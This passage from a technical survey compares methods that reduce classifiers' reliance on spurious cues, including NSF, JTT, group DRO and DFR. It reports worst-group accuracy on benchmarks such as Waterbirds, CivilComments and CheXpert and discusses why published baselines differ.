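Their method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), then computes a class average that gives equal weight to the means of the flagged and unflagged examples, which in theory cancels out the cue. NSF rescales each feature to bring examples closer to that average and retrains the final classifier. Worst-group accuracy was 91.1% on Waterbirds, 84.3% on CelebA, 73.1% on MultiNLI and 79.5% on CivilComments. Learning the rescaling took 1 to 15 seconds. Like EVaLS, NSF learns from the validation images, so its Waterbirds result benefits from their balanced backgrounds.

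Li and colleagues also swapped the target and the cue on CelebA, so that the network predicted gender and hair colour was the cue. ERM already reached 90.6% accuracy on the worst group, so the method had little to correct. It raised worst-group accuracy to 92.4% but lowered average accuracy from 98.6% to 95.8%.

Fazla and Hashemi use the history of each example's loss to separate difficult backgrounds from difficult birds. Their first model becomes increasingly biased because after every epoch it gives more weight to the examples it already fits best. The second model starts from the first model's predictions and learns to correct their errors. If the first model gives a waterbird on water a 95% probability of being a waterbird, the second has little to correct, but if it gives a waterbird on land only 5%, the second has to make up a difference of 2.9 in the logits to reach even odds.

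Each image's average loss in the two models gives separate difficulty scores for the cue and the core feature. The method keeps images with a high cue score and uses the core score to choose the rest, until it has a tenth of the training set. Class-balanced ERM on this tenth reached 91.9% on Waterbirds, close to the 92.7% from a random tenth balanced with true group labels. It reached 79.4% on MetaShift and 84.3% on UrbanCars-B, compared with 75.7% and 74.5% for training on all the data with balanced groups. But a random tenth with balanced groups reached 84.0% on UrbanCars-B, so the choice of images adds almost nothing there beyond correcting the group proportions. The choice seems to help on MetaShift, where the balanced random tenth reached only 70.1%.

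### Why published baselines differ

Worst-group accuracy for ordinary training (ERM) on Waterbirds ranges from 57.3% in Kumar's experiment to 72.6% in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so JTT's 86.7% is a gain of 14 to 29 points, depending on the baseline. The baselines differ partly because researchers choose settings differently. Liu and colleagues tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy, while Creager and colleagues reused earlier settings and got 60.3%.

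The choice matters even more on CivilComments. The ERM model from Liu and colleagues had 57.4% worst-group accuracy and 92.6% average accuracy, while the one Pezeshki and colleagues selected without group labels had 67.2% and 81.3%. A model that labels more comments as toxic gets more of the rare toxic comments right and more of the others wrong. A higher worst-group accuracy for the baseline on this dataset can therefore reflect a different trade-off between the classes without the model being better.

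Researchers also disagree about which methods count as label-free. Li and colleagues list JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds as obtained without validation group labels, but JTT reached only 62.5% without them in its original experiments. Fazla and Hashemi list EIIL and GEORGE as using no group labels. But Roburin and colleagues point out that both methods took their settings from the group DRO experiments, where Sagawa and colleagues had chosen them using true group labels.

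### Harder tests from 2025 and 2026

The best evidence here that these methods help on data without a planted cue comes from CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays. Li and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 31.2% for ERM, 60.4% for JTT, 70.2% for NSF and 74.5% for group DRO. But JTT had a lower average accuracy (75.2%) than ERM (89.8%) or NSF (81.9%).

Real medical datasets can also be much smaller than the usual benchmarks. In their 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested correction methods on nine datasets, eight of which had only 800 training and 200 validation images. The cue matched the label in 98% of the images in one or both classes, which left eight training and two validation images in each minority group. They tested DFR and group DRO with true labels, but not JTT or EIIL. The table gives the mean over the nine datasets, calculated from their results.

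| Method | Average over the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

Delzer and Bender gave DFR no extra held-out data, so it retrained the last layer on 32 images that the network had usually fitted perfectly. The loss was therefore already close to zero, leaving almost nothing to learn. DFR did much better on the ninth dataset, which had 93 images per group for retraining. Its advantage over JTT on the standard benchmarks seems to depend on having enough labelled images that the network has not seen.

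The most successful method generates altered images that change the network's prediction, then has a teacher check whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. The teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. The method therefore needs a reliable teacher instead of group labels.

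These conditions would be hard for an error split too. Most of the uncorrected networks fitted every minority training image, so a split based on their training errors could not have picked those images out. A group with two validation images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse for choosing a stopping time or a weight. Delzer and Bender also tried to recover the groups by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. This worked well for a simple brightness cue, but they could not obtain usable groups when the cue was gender. Automatic clustering almost always failed without manual correction.

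### Larger pretrained models

Most of the comparisons above use a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text, both small by current standards. Li and colleagues also tested NSF on a small vision transformer, a different type of image network, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 67.1% to 89.1%. This suggests that the groups can be detected in the features of more than one kind of network. None of these comparisons tests an error split on a large vision-language model or a large language model.

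JTT would take a lot of compute at that scale because it trains the whole model twice. Methods that work with frozen features, such as EVaLS, NSF and XRM with linear twins, would be easier to adapt. Fazla and Hashemi provide limited evidence about larger models' features. They tested an existing method that selects training images by combining difficulty scores with a measure of similarity. On MetaShift, worst-group accuracy was 26.9% when the similarities came from a ResNet and 78.0% when they came from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. On Waterbirds, the results were almost equal, at 89.9% and 90.4%. CLIP's features still reflect the background cue, though. Fazla and Hashemi's examples of Waterbirds images with the highest CLIP similarity often share a background but contain very different birds.
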